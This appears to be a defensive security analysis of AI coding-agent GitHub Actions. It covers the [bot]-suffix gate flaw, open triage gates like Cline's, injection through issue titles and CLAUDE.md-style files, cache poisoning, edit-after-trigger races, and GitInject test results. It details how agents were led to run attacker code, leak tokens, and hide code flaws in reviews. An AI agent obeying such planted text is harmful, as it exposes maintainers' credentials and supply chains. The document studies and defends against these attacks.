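A project can instead set read-only permissions itself. The agent then can't use that token to push or merge, but the workflow may hold other credentials, such as the key for its language model. Khan's *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular* describes a workflow that an attacker could exploit through the shared cache, even though it had a read-only token and no secrets. GitHub's newer limits on writing to the default branch's cache reduce this risk.

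### What zizmor and poutine detect

zizmor is a linter, a program that looks for mistakes in code without running it. Its `bot-conditions` rule checks the conditions that decide whether a job or step runs, and flags those that compare the actor with a bot. It reports high confidence when that comparison alone can let the job or step run, and medium confidence when another condition must also hold.

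The rule misses some versions of the mistake. In version 1.25.0, it looks for conditions that test whether the actor equals a bot's name, so it does not report the "not equal" test in GitHub's troubleshooting guide or a condition that checks whether the actor appears in a list.

poutine, BoostSecurity's open-source scanner, has a narrower rule. BoostSecurity's *Confused Deputy Auto-Merge* describes it as detecting workflows on events such as `pull_request_target` that trust a bot's name in `github.actor` and then do something privileged, typically a merge. It recommends testing the author and rejecting forks, or using an action built to merge Dependabot's updates safely.

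zizmor's bot rule does not inspect the settings that a workflow passes to an action, so it will not warn a project that has added Dependabot to `allowed_bots`. A separate zizmor rule does flag any use of `pull_request_target`, which may draw attention to the same workflow. poutine's published examples cover only conditions in the workflow file. A project that uses an AI action should therefore check its list of allowed bots by hand, even if both linters report no problems.

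## Claude Code Action and Codex Action: trusting any name that ends in [bot]

A project that adds Dependabot to `allowed_bots` chooses to trust one particular bot. Until January 2026, Claude Code Action could also start for bots the project had not chosen to trust, because part of its gate accepted any account whose name ended in [bot]. Codex Action contained almost the same line of code, but it applied only when an optional setting was enabled.

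### What Claude Code Action can do

A developer can mention Claude in an issue or pull request to have it answer a question, fix a bug or push a change. A project can also give Claude a standing instruction to carry out on a schedule or whenever a chosen event occurs.

Claude Code Action acts on GitHub as the Claude GitHub App unless the project supplies another token. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, an owner who installs the App grants it permissions that include read and write access to code, issues, pull requests, discussions and workflow files. The action uses only the permissions for code, issues and pull requests. The others are for other Anthropic products that share the App, and GitHub doesn't let an owner accept only some of the permissions. An organisation that wants to grant only those the action uses has to create its own App.

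Anthropic limits each token to the repository where the workflow runs. By default, when someone asks Claude for a change, it pushes its commits to a new branch and posts a link that a person has to click to open the pull request. This gives people a chance to review Claude's work, but someone who copies the agent's token can ignore the link and write to the repository directly.

By default, therefore, only accounts with write access may start the action on issue and pull request events.

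### Tag mode and agent mode

Claude Code Action runs in tag mode when the workflow file contains no instruction for Claude. Claude then waits until someone mentions it, assigns it an issue or applies a chosen label. If the workflow file contains an instruction, the action runs in agent mode and starts on any event the project has selected, without needing a mention. Anthropic also calls these interactive mode and automation mode.

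Anthropic used agent mode to sort new issues in its own Claude Code repository. Agent mode suits this job because people who report bugs rarely think to summon an agent. But Claude then reads whatever the person opening the issue has written, so the project's safety depends heavily on checking who that person is.

### How any bot passed the check

RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, reported the flaw to Anthropic on 12 January 2026. The function that checked for write access approved any actor whose name ended in [bot] without looking up the account's permission on the repository.

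Anthropic probably needed some exception for Apps because the permission API does not cover them. RyotaK notes that the exception seems reasonable at first, because GitHub Apps are usually trusted tools that a repository's admins installed.

This assumption was wrong because an App only has to be registered, not installed, to open an issue on a public repository. A stranger can therefore use their own App to open one without an admin's approval. The issue starts the workflow, and the actor's name ends in [bot].

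The exception was too broad even for Apps that an admin had installed. An admin might install an App that can comment on issues but not change code, and the function would approve it as if it had write access. Private repositories, which a stranger's App cannot reach, still had this milder problem.

Tag mode was safe from a stranger's App because it also looked up the actor's account type on GitHub and rejected any account that was not an ordinary user. Agent mode lacked this check, even though Anthropic had already stated on its security page in November 2025 that Apps and bots could not trigger the action by default. A developer who read that page would have had no reason to suspect that the rule applied only in tag mode.

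### From sorting issues to changing code

A stranger who got past the check still needed a successful prompt injection. The agent that sorted issues in the Claude Code repository may not look worth attacking, since its permitted tools could list labels, read and search issues, and update an issue, but could not change code.

The job that ran the agent also held the credentials for requesting the OIDC token that the action exchanges for an installation token. Claude Code runs some file-reading commands without asking for approval. RyotaK used prompt injection to make the agent read the job's credentials and copy them into an issue, where an outsider could see them. Someone with those credentials can make the same exchange for a token with write access to code, issues, pull requests and workflow files.

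RyotaK published a screenshot of a test commit made through the vulnerability, which is good evidence that an attacker could use an issue to change code. In the example, a separate setting also let all users trigger the issue-sorting workflow, so a stranger would not have needed an App. A workflow without that setting would have depended on the faulty check.

A similar agent-mode workflow ran in Claude Code Action's own repository. Limiting the token to that repository helps little, because other projects download and run its code. Wiz's count of more than 12,000 public workflows gives some idea of how far a malicious change could have spread.

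RyotaK's claim that every repository using the action would have been compromised is slightly too strong, because a project that pinned the action to an exact commit would have kept running the old code. Anthropic's sample workflows instead refer to the label `v1`, which can later point to newer code, so projects that copied them could have received the malicious version without changing anything.

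RyotaK reports no real attacks that used the [bot] flaw, only attacks that exploited variants of the setting that opens a workflow to everyone.

### The repair and later hardening

RyotaK's timeline dates Anthropic's repair to 16 January, four days after the report. GitHub shows the merge on 15 January, a difference that time zones may explain. The repair, *fix* (ashwin-ant, 2026), was a small change that made agent mode run the account-type check tag mode already used. Agent mode then rejected every bot unless the project had admitted it through `allowed_bots`. The change appeared in version 1.0.30.

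ashwin-ant gave a different reason for the change. Updates to pull requests had been starting Claude again and again in quick succession, and some users had received bans as a result. The public description doesn't mention strangers' Apps. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid drawing attention to the flaw before projects had updated, although nothing in the description confirms this.

Anthropic's main guide still explains the check as a way to keep bots from triggering Claude in a loop, while the more important reason is on the separate security page. A developer who reads only the main guide's explanation, and whose workflow cannot loop, might conclude that admitting every bot is harmless.

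The repair also broke a legitimate workflow at kernel-patches, a project that runs AI reviews of changes to the Linux kernel. Ihor Solodrai, a developer there, explained on 19 January that the project had "unknowingly relied on the bug". A bot had been starting the reviews, although the project had never added it to `allowed_bots`. Solodrai restored the reviews by adding the bot to that list.

RyotaK describes several rounds of Anthropic's fixes to Claude Code Action and new bypasses between February and April, and says that Anthropic had fixed the reported vulnerabilities as of version 1.0.94. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* also places the patches in that version. The [bot] fix had already been available since 1.0.30, so a project running a version between the two was protected from strangers' Apps by default but lacked some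 of the later defences.

Several of those defences make it harder for a misled agent to reveal secrets. Anthropic no longer publishes a summary of each run by default, and it removed secrets from the data available to programs that Claude starts. Anthropic calls this removal a best-effort measure and describes it as part of the setting that admits users without write access, so a project that admits bots through `allowed_bots` may not have the same protection. Anthropic also addressed another way around the gate, which is to make edits after a workflow has started.

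Anthropic rated the vulnerabilities 7.8 out of 10, or high severity, under version 4.0 of CVSS, a common scale for rating security flaws. It paid RyotaK a $3,800 bounty and another $1,000 for bypasses. RyotaK argues that researchers have too little incentive to look for such flaws, given how much damage a single flaw could do.

### Codex Action's optional setting

Wiz found a nearly identical test in Codex Action, but it ran only if the project had turned on `allow-bots`. A developer might have turned that on for one release bot without realising that it admitted every GitHub App, including those registered by strangers.

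According to Wiz, a project using Claude Code Action also had to relax its settings before a stranger's App could get in. That is true of tag mode, and of agent mode since the fix. But RyotaK found that, before the fix, agent mode let a stranger's App in under the default settings.

An attacker who passed the check would usually have gained less in Codex Action than in Claude Code Action. According to Wiz, Codex could by default write files only in its workspace, ran commands in a restricted environment and could not open pull requests. OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* also provides a sample workflow with two jobs. The first runs Codex and can only read the repository. The second has permission to comment and posts Codex's final message.

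With this division, hostile text could distort a review but would not give its author a token that can change code. Codex might still reveal the project's OpenAI key, so by default the action removes Codex's ability to run commands as the machine's administrator.

After Wiz's research, OpenAI added the `allow-bot-users` list, which does not support an asterisk to mean every bot. `allow-bots` still admits `github-actions[bot]`, but this exception is easier to defend than the old suffix test because a workflow's own token does not work on other repositories.

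Anthropic still lets a project admit all bots by setting `allowed_bots` to an asterisk. In its revised documentation, Anthropic warns that an admitted bot does not have to be installed on the repository, and that an asterisk may let anyone's App start the action with a prompt the App controls. It recommends naming particular bots instead, or giving the workflow as few permissions as possible if the project needs the asterisk.

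OpenAI's change protects developers better because it works even if they never read the security page. Anthropic's approach is more flexible for unusual projects, but a developer can still recreate the original problem with a single character.

### Allowed names that nobody has registered

Listing each bot by name excludes most strangers' Apps, but Wiz found a way around this too. If a project lists a name that no App currently holds, a stranger may be able to register an App under that name and pass the check.

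Wiz calls these entries "Dangling GitHub Apps", by analogy with internet domains that other systems still trust after their owners gave them up. An entry could become dangling if a developer misspelled a name, copied a list from another project, or left an App on the list after its owner renamed or deleted it.

App names are unique, so a stranger cannot use this method to impersonate a well-known bot that still exists. An internal tool with an obscure name is a more likely target, especially if the project has stopped using it. Wiz shows that some App names are available and others are not, but it doesn't identify a project that an attacker broke into this way, so it is unclear how common such break-ins are.

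Anthropic's advice to list only trusted App names doesn't solve this problem, because the developer may still trust the name of an App that no longer exists. A project should look up each App on its list, confirm who owns it, and remove any entry it cannot match to a real App. It should repeat this periodically, since an owner can rename an App later.

### Today's defaults

The current documentation for both actions gives these rules:

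| | Claude Code Action | Codex Action |
|---|---|---|
| Who may start it by default | Users with write access | Users with write access |
| Are bots admitted by default? | No | No |
| Setting for bots | `allowed_bots` accepts names or an asterisk | `allow-bots` covers `github-actions[bot]`; `allow-bot-users` accepts names only |
| Must an admitted bot have write access? | No | No |

Claude Code Action checks for write access only on issue and pull request events, but it checks for bots on every event. Because nobody requests a scheduled run, the run skips the write-access check. GitHub still attributes it to a user, usually the last person to change the schedule. If a bot made that change, Claude Code Action rejects the run unless the project has listed the bot as allowed.

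Anthropic calls the check for bots a "human actor" check, but service accounts pass it just as people do, so it doesn't establish that a person is present. On an issue or pull request, the service account must also have write access, which keeps out service accounts created by strangers. The "human actor" check doesn't stop someone who has stolen the token of a service account that the project trusts.

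By default, both actions check a person's permissions in the repository, but for a bot they check whether the project has listed it. Listing a bot may therefore give it more influence through the agent than it has by itself.

### Four ways to identify an App

A gate could recognise a trusted App by the [bot] suffix, by its full name, by its numeric account ID, or by confirming that the project has installed it with write permission. The table shows which Apps would pass each check, assuming the project has listed the relevant name or ID where the check requires a list.

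| Check | Unknown App registered by a stranger | Stranger's App under a listed name that was free | Listed App that the project has uninstalled | Trusted App that a stranger has induced to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name ends in [bot] | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Full name is on the list | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Numeric ID is on the list | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
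| Installed with write permission | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The suffix is useful for distinguishing Apps from ordinary accounts, for example to prevent loops. It provides no reason to let an App in.

People can easily read and review a full name. It works well while the intended App exists and keeps its name, so it is a reasonable choice for a well-known bot but a poorer one for a tool that a small team may soon abandon.

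Checking an account's numeric ID removes the risk of a reused name. Claude Code Action could probably do this without another request, because a reviewer's sample test for ashwin-ant's repair includes a numeric ID in the same GitHub reply as the account type. However, `allowed_bots` and `allow-bot-users` both take usernames. A project that wants this protection can add a condition to its workflow file that compares the ID of the issue's or pull request's author with the ID it expects.

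An App's ID still doesn't show what access the App has, because the ID stays the same after a project uninstalls the App or reduces its permissions. Checking that the App is installed with write permission is closest to the rule both actions apply to people, because it depends on a decision by someone in charge of the repository. Wiz identifies the lack of such a check as the central mistake in both actions.

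That test would be harder to build. The gate would need a reliable way to find out which Apps the project has installed and what each may do, which might require a credential with extra access. The test would also reject some legitimate bots. For instance, a bot that reports failed tests may have a good reason to start an agent but no need to change code. A project could accept that bot by its numeric ID and give the agent a read-only token.

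Combining the ID and installation checks would prevent impersonation and exclude Apps the project no longer uses. However, an App could pass both checks while acting on a stranger's behalf, as Dependabot did, so the project would still have to check who wrote the text or code that the agent is about to read.

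## Cline's issue-triage agent: a gate left open to everyone

The [bot] flaw gave strangers access that projects believed they had blocked. Other projects deliberately give everyone access, usually so that an agent can triage new issues by reading and labelling each one and perhaps replying. Cline, a company that makes an open-source AI coding tool of the same name, did this in December 2025. Two months later, someone published an unauthorised version of its software.

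### Why triage agents drop the identity check

A check for write access suits an agent that changes code on request, but not one that triages issues. Many people who report bugs to a public project have no role on it, and an agent that ignored them would skip the issues maintainers most want sorted.

Maintainers have good reason to want a triage agent. GitHub's *Meet the Workflows* (2026) describes triage agents as a way to understand new issues without reviewing each one by hand. According to Adnan Khan's *Clinejection* (2026), Cline wanted its agent to respond first to issues, to reduce maintainers' workload.

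GitHub's sample agent shows how little access issue triage needs. It can read issues, choose from a fixed list of seven labels and post comments. A hostile issue might lead it to apply the wrong label or post a misleading comment, but it cannot change code. With limits like these, a project can reasonably let strangers trigger the agent.

### The `allowed_non_write_users` setting

Claude Code Action's `allowed_non_write_users` setting lets people without write access trigger the agent. It accepts a list of usernames, or an asterisk to allow every GitHub user. The setting works only when the project supplies its own token, so that the agent does not use the Claude App's more powerful one. Projects usually supply the workflow's GITHUB_TOKEN.

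Anthropic calls the setting "a significant security risk" and recommends it only for workflows with extremely limited permissions, such as one that labels issues and can write to nothing else. Its security page included this warning by 20 November 2025, a month before Cline added its agent.

RyotaK found that Anthropic used the asterisk in its example triage workflow and explained in a comment that triage required it if people without write access opened issues. The comment was accurate but did not repeat the warning, and many projects copied the setting along with the rest of the file.

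RyotaK argues that even the recommended use is too permissive. Write access to issues lets an attacker edit or delete other people's issues, and the job also needs an Anthropic API key, which is itself worth stealing. A command for reading issues could also send secrets to an outside server, so Anthropic wrapped it to accept only an issue number. RyotaK still advises against the setting, even when a workflow's permissions offer no obvious way to leak data.

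### What Cline's agent could do

Cline added its triage workflow on 21 December 2025, with the setting at an asterisk. Labelling a bug report requires almost none of the tools the workflow gave Claude. According to *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account of the incident, Claude could run shell commands while it analysed an issue from any GitHub user. Khan lists its other tools, which let it write and edit files, fetch web pages and search the web.

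The workflow also inserted the issue's title directly into Claude's instructions. Khan tested this on a copy of the repository, using a title disguised as an error message. Claude Opus 4.5 followed the false instructions in every attempt and ran code that Khan controlled.

Cline had limited the job's GitHub token so that it could read the code and write to issues but not push. The only other secret the job could directly access was the Anthropic key. These permissions were close to the ones Anthropic's warning allows. The main danger was the agent's shell access, which a developer who checked only the token's permissions would have missed because it is not a GitHub permission.

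### How a job that could not push endangered releases

Cline also ran a nightly workflow that published test versions of its software. To save time, it restored its dependencies from the GitHub Actions cache, which it shared with the triage workflow because both ran on the default branch. Someone who could run code in the triage job could replace the cached files with altered ones, which the nightly workflow would then run in a job that held Cline's publishing credentials.

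GitHub does not let a workflow overwrite an existing cache entry, and the triage job had no permission to delete one. But GitHub discards old entries when the cache grows too large, so an attacker could force the legitimate ones out. Khan says this became much easier in November 2025, when GitHub began discarding entries immediately instead of once a day.

The workflow for production releases did not use the cache, but Khan explains that anyone with the credentials for nightly test releases could still publish production versions of Cline's editor extension and command-line tool. The two stores that carried the extension, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, tie a token to a publisher rather than to a single extension, and Cline published both versions under the same identity. npm, the JavaScript package registry that carried the command-line tool, can tie a token to one package, but Cline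 used the same package for nightly and production releases. Cline's plugin for JetBrains editors had separate credentials, which this flaw did not expose.

Cline had protected its source code from the triage job, but its releases also depended on files in the cache, which the job could change. GitHub's newer limits on writing to the cache close this route.

### The disclosure and the unauthorised release

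Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026 and followed up several times, but received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and within 30 minutes Cline removed the vulnerable workflows and began replacing its credentials.

During the replacement, Cline deleted the wrong npm token. Its staff checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens, but it did not list the exposed one. On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed Khan to say they held working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked every old token.

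At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The program itself was identical to the previous version, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source AI agent. Cline published a corrected version at 11:23 a.m., about eight hours later. The incident did not affect Cline's editor extensions.

AI Agent Knowledge Base's *Clinejection* reports about 4,000 installations. Cline's post-mortem gives no figure, but 4,000 is plausible. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* reproduces an estimate from the security company Socket of around 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 every eight hours on average. Downloads include those by automated systems and repeat installations, so fewer people may have been affected.

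Cline describes the impact as low because OpenClaw is legitimate software, but the same token could have published malware.

### What Cline confirmed about the stolen token

Rizwan confirms that the triage workflow was vulnerable, that the npm token was exposed and that a third party used it on 17 February. He explains how an attacker could have used an issue to obtain the token, but does not say that the third party obtained it this way or who they were.

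Khan's evidence is circumstantial. Several of Cline's nightly runs failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way characteristic of Cacheract, a tool Khan had released to demonstrate attacks on the cache. This suggests someone tampered with Cline's cache before Khan published anything about it. Khan says he ran his own tests only on a copy. He calls the triage workflow the most obvious way in but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it. He also only presumes that the same person published version 2.3.0.

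Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states as fact that an unknown actor exploited the same flaw, while the AI Incident Database says only that someone "reportedly" did. The inference is strong because the failed runs were in the workflows that held the publishing credentials. But neither Cline nor Khan identifies a GitHub issue that hijacked the agent, so it is likely but not proven that a prompt injection led to the release.

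### How Cline and Anthropic responded

Cline removed its AI triage workflows. It says any future ones will be read-only and have no shell access, because giving an agent a shell while it reads untrusted text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". It also stopped using the cache in workflows that hold publishing credentials and replaced its long-lived npm token with OIDC. When it replaces a credential, it now tests whether the old one still works.

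Anthropic kept the setting but added safeguards. *Add non-write users check workflow* (OctavianGuzu, 2026) introduced an automatic comment requesting a security review whenever a pull request in Anthropic's repository adds or changes the setting. In version 1.0.77, Anthropic began removing its own and cloud providers' credentials from programs that Claude starts. Microsoft (2026) later found that this removal did not cover Claude's file-reading tool, so a hostile issue could still expose secrets.

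Removing credentials in this way would not have protected Cline's releases, because the attacker only needed to run code in a job that shared a cache with the nightly workflow.

### How common open gates are

Cline's mistake was not unusual. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,033 AI-related actions and found that only 21 had a setting to control who could start them. The researchers used a language model to classify the actions and checked a random sample of 100 by hand. The model agreed with them on 95.9% of the details.

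They then built TaintAWI, a program that traces text through a workflow file without running the workflow. It starts from text a stranger can write, such as an issue's title, and follows it into a model's instructions. It also follows the model's answer into any later script that uses it. Finally, it discards cases where an access check would keep the stranger out.

The researchers ran TaintAWI on 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories, and it reported 519 vulnerabilities. They reviewed each by hand and judged 496 exploitable, 343 of which were previously unknown. The most common possible source of hostile text, in 429 of the 496 (86.5%), was an issue's title or description, which triage agents read.

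In 419 of the 496 cases, a later script acted on the model's answer, for instance by applying the labels it suggested. A project can have this problem even if it gives the model no tools. GitHub's template for summarising new issues placed the model's summary inside a command, so an attacker who manipulated the summary could run their own commands. GitHub corrected the template in February 2026, but 93 of the workflows that TaintAWI reported still used the old version. More than 100 projects had also adopted a flawed triage example from Google, or a close variant of it.

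Default settings made a large difference. TaintAWI found 881 workflows in which a stranger's text could reach a model or a later script, and 362 of them had an effective access check. Of those 362, 335 had a check built into the action and 56 had one in the workflow file, with some having both. The counts of effective checks may be too high, because the study's examples of checks in workflow files include a test for the COLLABORATOR label, which does not prove write access.

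AI Inference, which has no built-in check, accounted for 393 of the confirmed cases, about half of the 795 workflows that used it. Claude Code Action appeared in 5,212 workflows but accounted for only 13 cases, or about one in 400. Its default check probably explains much of this gap, but TaintAWI's method may explain some of it too. TaintAWI looks for hostile text that the workflow file itself passes to the model, so it will probably miss cases where the file passes only an issue number and the agent then fetches the text.

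Wang and colleagues recommend that second arrangement as safer, provided the agent fetches the issue with a restricted command. It keeps a stranger's words out of the maintainer's instructions, but the agent still reads those words. The issue-sorting agent that RyotaK hijacked in Anthropic's repository worked this way.

The researchers had trouble getting the flaws fixed. They prioritized 187 of the unknown cases, but 102 of those repositories offered no private way to report a vulnerability. They formally reported the other 85. By publication, they had received 26 responses, and maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 cases.

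### Whether the model refuses

A project might let anyone trigger its agent and rely on the model to ignore hostile instructions. TaintAWI does not count a prompt line telling the model to ignore such attacks as a defense, because the same model also reads the attack. Experiments are needed to show whether models refuse in practice.

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on live GitHub workflows. For each run, the researchers' software created a new repository, installed a workflow, submitted the hostile text as an issue, comment or pull request and waited for the agent to finish. It then checked what had changed on GitHub and deleted the repository. For attacks meant to make a reviewer overlook a flaw, a language model judged the result, and the researchers checked each verdict they reported.

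Live runs were worthwhile because whether an attack works depends on details such as where a job stores its token. Of 14 attack routes that succeeded in live runs, AgentDojo, the best of three simulated benchmarks, wrongly predicted that 10 would fail. The other two predicted that all 14 would fail.

The researchers tried 11 named attacks on five workflows that used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Not every attack suited every workflow, but 15 of the 23 combinations that remained succeeded with at least one model. At least one serious attack worked against each provider's agent. The table shows how many attacks worked against each model, excluding attacks that only ran up costs and two tests of Cline's agent.

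| Model | Text in an issue or pull request | Configuration file in a pull request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

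Six of the nine models resisted every attack in the first column. One of the workflows was a Claude triage agent much like Cline's, with `allowed_non_write_users` open to everyone and no limit on its tools. All three Claude models refused to follow instructions in an issue to reveal the agent's token or list private repositories.

These refusals are encouraging, but Khan got Claude Opus 4.5 to run his code in every attempt. He used a different model and a different disguise, and the tests don't show which mattered more. Isbarov and colleagues also ran each attack only five times per model, and they calculate that an attack that failed all five times could still have a success rate as high as 43%. A stranger who can open issues freely can keep trying new wording.

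In one attack, a very long pull request description led the agent to do needless work at the owner's expense. The attack succeeded on all four workflows where the researchers tried it. With Claude, each such pull request cost $1.11, and a run in which the model refused still cost $0.32.

### Configuration files in unmerged changes

The second column of the table concerns files such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and GEMINI.md, in which maintainers write standing instructions for an agent. The agent loads these files before it starts work and treats them as coming from the project, on the assumption that someone with write access approved them. But when a workflow downloads the code from a stranger's pull request for review, it also downloads any configuration files the stranger has added or changed.

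In one test, a pull request added a security module with a subtle flaw, together with a configuration file stating that a separate team reviewed that kind of code. Claude followed the file and did not report the flaw, but it did report the flaw when the researchers left the file out.

Seven of the nine models followed the configuration file in both attacks. The researchers also tested these seven with the same instructions in the pull request's description. In 10 of the 14 comparisons, the instructions worked in the file but failed in the description. A second test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that the exact wording was not the reason. Another model rewrote each instruction ten ways, and every version worked in the file while none worked in the description.

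Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both attacks, so better models may help. But a project cannot count on its next model to solve the problem, because Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Google model in the study, followed the file both times.

A stranger's file can still manipulate the agent's review under GitHub's safer `pull_request` event, because the agent only has to read the file, not run the stranger's code. The event does withhold the project's secrets from forks, and stealing the Gemini key worked only under `pull_request_target`. Requiring a maintainer to approve each run helps only if the maintainer spots the problem first, because the agent loads the same file once the run starts.

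### What each defence costs

Isbarov and colleagues tested several defences against the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests. They also ran five ordinary reviews to see how much useful work each defence prevented.

| Defence | Attacks that still worked (of 9) | Ordinary reviews completed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Not storing the job's token with the downloaded code | 6 | 5 |
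| Restricting the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
| Removing Markdown files, including configuration files | 3 | 4 |
| The three defences above together | 2 | 4 |
| Accepting only authors with a trusted association | 0 | 4 |
| All four together | 0 | 3 |

Keeping the token out of the downloaded code is a one-line change that had no drawbacks in these tests, so any project can make it. Restricting tools stopped credential theft but not manipulated reviews, because a reviewer can overlook a flaw without using any tools. Removing Markdown files also hides legitimate documentation changes, and this defence would miss the other file types from which agents are starting to load instructions.

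Checking the author's identity was the only defence that stopped all nine attacks on its own. The researchers note that this partly reflects their choice of attacks, all of which came from outsiders. The filter also refuses to serve any outsiders. A project can accept that for code review if maintainers are willing to review outside contributions themselves. A triage agent with the same filter would ignore the issues from outsiders that it is meant to read, so its safety has to come from limits on what it can do and on what later scripts do with its answers.

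## Text that changes after a trusted person has started the agent

A gate checks a single event, such as a maintainer's comment asking an agent to fix a bug, but the agent reads the issue later. GitHub first has to find a machine for the job, and the action then has to start, check the maintainer's access and request the issue and its comments. GitHub returns the text as it stands at the time of that request. If someone has changed the text since the maintainer commented, the agent works from words the maintainer never saw, even though the gate checked the maintainer correctly.

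Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. An action could avoid much of the risk by using only the event data, which doesn't change after GitHub sends it. But that data doesn't include the earlier discussion, which an agent needs to read if it's asked to "use the second approach".

### Editing a trusted user's issue

Claude Code Action's standard workflow can start when someone with write access mentions Claude in a new issue. RyotaK found that anyone with permission to edit issues could rewrite that issue before the action fetched it. GitHub would still list the trusted user as the author, so Claude would receive the altered text as that user's request.

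A person who can edit other people's issues usually has the write role and could start the agent anyway. The danger came from tokens that can write to issues but not to code. An outsider could get such a token by hijacking a triage agent that was open to everyone, as Cline's was. The outsider could then edit a trusted user's issue to mislead the coding agent into revealing the credentials for the Claude App's more powerful token.

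Each workflow might have looked reasonable when reviewed on its own, but the attack worked because one could change what the other read. RyotaK doesn't report anyone using the full sequence against a real project.

### Anthropic's cut-off time

Anthropic had already dealt with part of this problem. NewReleases, a site that tracks software updates, lists a comment filter in version 1.0.3 of the action, long before the version that fixed the [bot] flaw. Anthropic's *Claude Code Action* describes the filter as a way to stop people from editing comments after Claude has been triggered. The action records the time of the triggering event and leaves out any comment or review posted or last edited after it.

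That description doesn't mention the issue's text, which RyotaK showed an attacker could change. After RyotaK's report, Anthropic made the action ignore issues, as well as comments, that someone had edited after the trigger. Anthropic also made the action take the issue's title from the original event data, so later edits to the title have no effect.

Ignoring edited text is a sensible default, but if a maintainer corrects a typing error just after starting the agent, the agent may never see the corrected text. An attacker who can edit comments could also make the filter remove a maintainer's warning, such as "do not change the login code", by editing that comment after the trigger.

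Anthropic describes the original filter as covering tag mode and a review mode, in which the action collects the discussion and passes it to Claude. In agent mode, Claude may fetch an issue with its own tools, as it did in Anthropic's issue-sorting workflow. A filter on the text the action collects would not cover text Claude fetches itself.

### How a triage collaborator could move the cut-off

The filter also works only if it uses the right time. Jha's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes a case in which version 1.0.185 used the wrong one. Jha works at CodeAnt AI, which sells code-review software and reported the flaw to Anthropic on 5 August 2026.

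A project can have Claude start when someone applies a chosen label to an issue. The action correctly checked whether the account that applied the label had write access. To find out when the label was applied, it requested the issue's history from GitHub and used the time of the newest event with the same label, without checking who had caused that event.

A triage collaborator, who can apply labels but not change code, could therefore create a newer label event and move the cut-off for a run that a maintainer had started. CodeAnt's example has this timeline:

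- **9:59:** The issue already contains a task written by a maintainer.
- **10:01:** The maintainer applies the label, and the action will accept this event because the maintainer has write access.
- **10:02:** A triage collaborator posts a comment.
- **10:03:** The collaborator causes another event with the same label.

The correct cut-off is 10:01, which excludes the comment. But if the maintainer's run looks up the history after 10:03, it uses the collaborator's event as the cut-off and includes the comment. The gate rejects the run started by the collaborator's label event, but this doesn't protect the run the maintainer authorised.

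The collaborator could have posted the same comment before 10:01, and the action would have included it properly. The maintainer would then have had a chance to read it before applying the label, but the flaw removed that chance.

### What CodeAnt's tests showed

CodeAnt tested the flaw in two parts. The first ran the parts of the action's own code that check access, find the cut-off and assemble Claude's instructions, using simulated replies from GitHub. The second ran the Claude Code program with its usual tag-mode tools on a local repository to see whether the comment could affect a commit.

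The maintainer's task was to copy the latest release-approval value from the discussion into a file and push it. The collaborator's comment supplied a value but gave Claude no instructions. CodeAnt compared five situations:

| Situation | Cut-off | Collaborator's comment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborator tries to start the agent directly | Not reached | Not read | The gate rejects the run |
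| Only the maintainer applies the label | 10:01 | Excluded | No file with the collaborator's value |
| Collaborator later applies a different label | 10:01 | Excluded | No file with the collaborator's value |
| Collaborator later applies the same label | 10:03 | Included | The agent commits and pushes the value |
| Same label again, but the action requires the same actor | 10:01 | Excluded | No file with the collaborator's value |

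The results were the same in three consecutive runs. The different-label test shows that not all later activity on the issue moves the cut-off.

Better models would not remove this flaw, because the attack didn't rely on Claude obeying a hostile instruction. The maintainer had asked for the latest value, so even a model that resists prompt injection could have copied the collaborator's.

The tests are strong evidence of the error in the code but weaker evidence of how often an attack would succeed. CodeAnt used a local stand-in for the model service and did not try to win the race against a live job on GitHub. In the example, the attack works only if the maintainer's job has not yet looked up the history two minutes after the label event. A long queue would make that more likely, while a job that started at once might leave too little time.

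Jha lists four conditions for an attack:

- The project starts the action from a label and gives it a token that can write to the repository.
- The attacker has the triage role.
- The attacker acts before the authorised job finishes its lookup.
- The new text can affect the result of the maintainer's task.

Anthropic confirmed the flaw on 13 August and gave it a CVSS score of 7.5 (high severity). The score is based on an attacker needing some access and suitable conditions, and on a serious effect on the confidentiality and availability of the project's systems. CodeAnt's test demonstrated only an unauthorised change to a file.

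CodeAnt had no confirmed fixed version to report when it finished its account on 24 August. For projects without a confirmed fix, Jha recommends restricting who can apply the label and reviewing the agent's commits before any other automated job uses them. Restricting the label may be difficult because the triage role includes applying labels. A project could instead start the agent from a maintainer's comment, since the event data for a new comment includes the time it was posted.

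### Choosing the right event

Both cases support the rule that whichever event passed the check must also determine what the agent reads. In RyotaK's case, the action checked the person who opened the issue but read a later version of the issue. In CodeAnt's case, the action checked the maintainer's label event but took the cut-off from the collaborator's label event.

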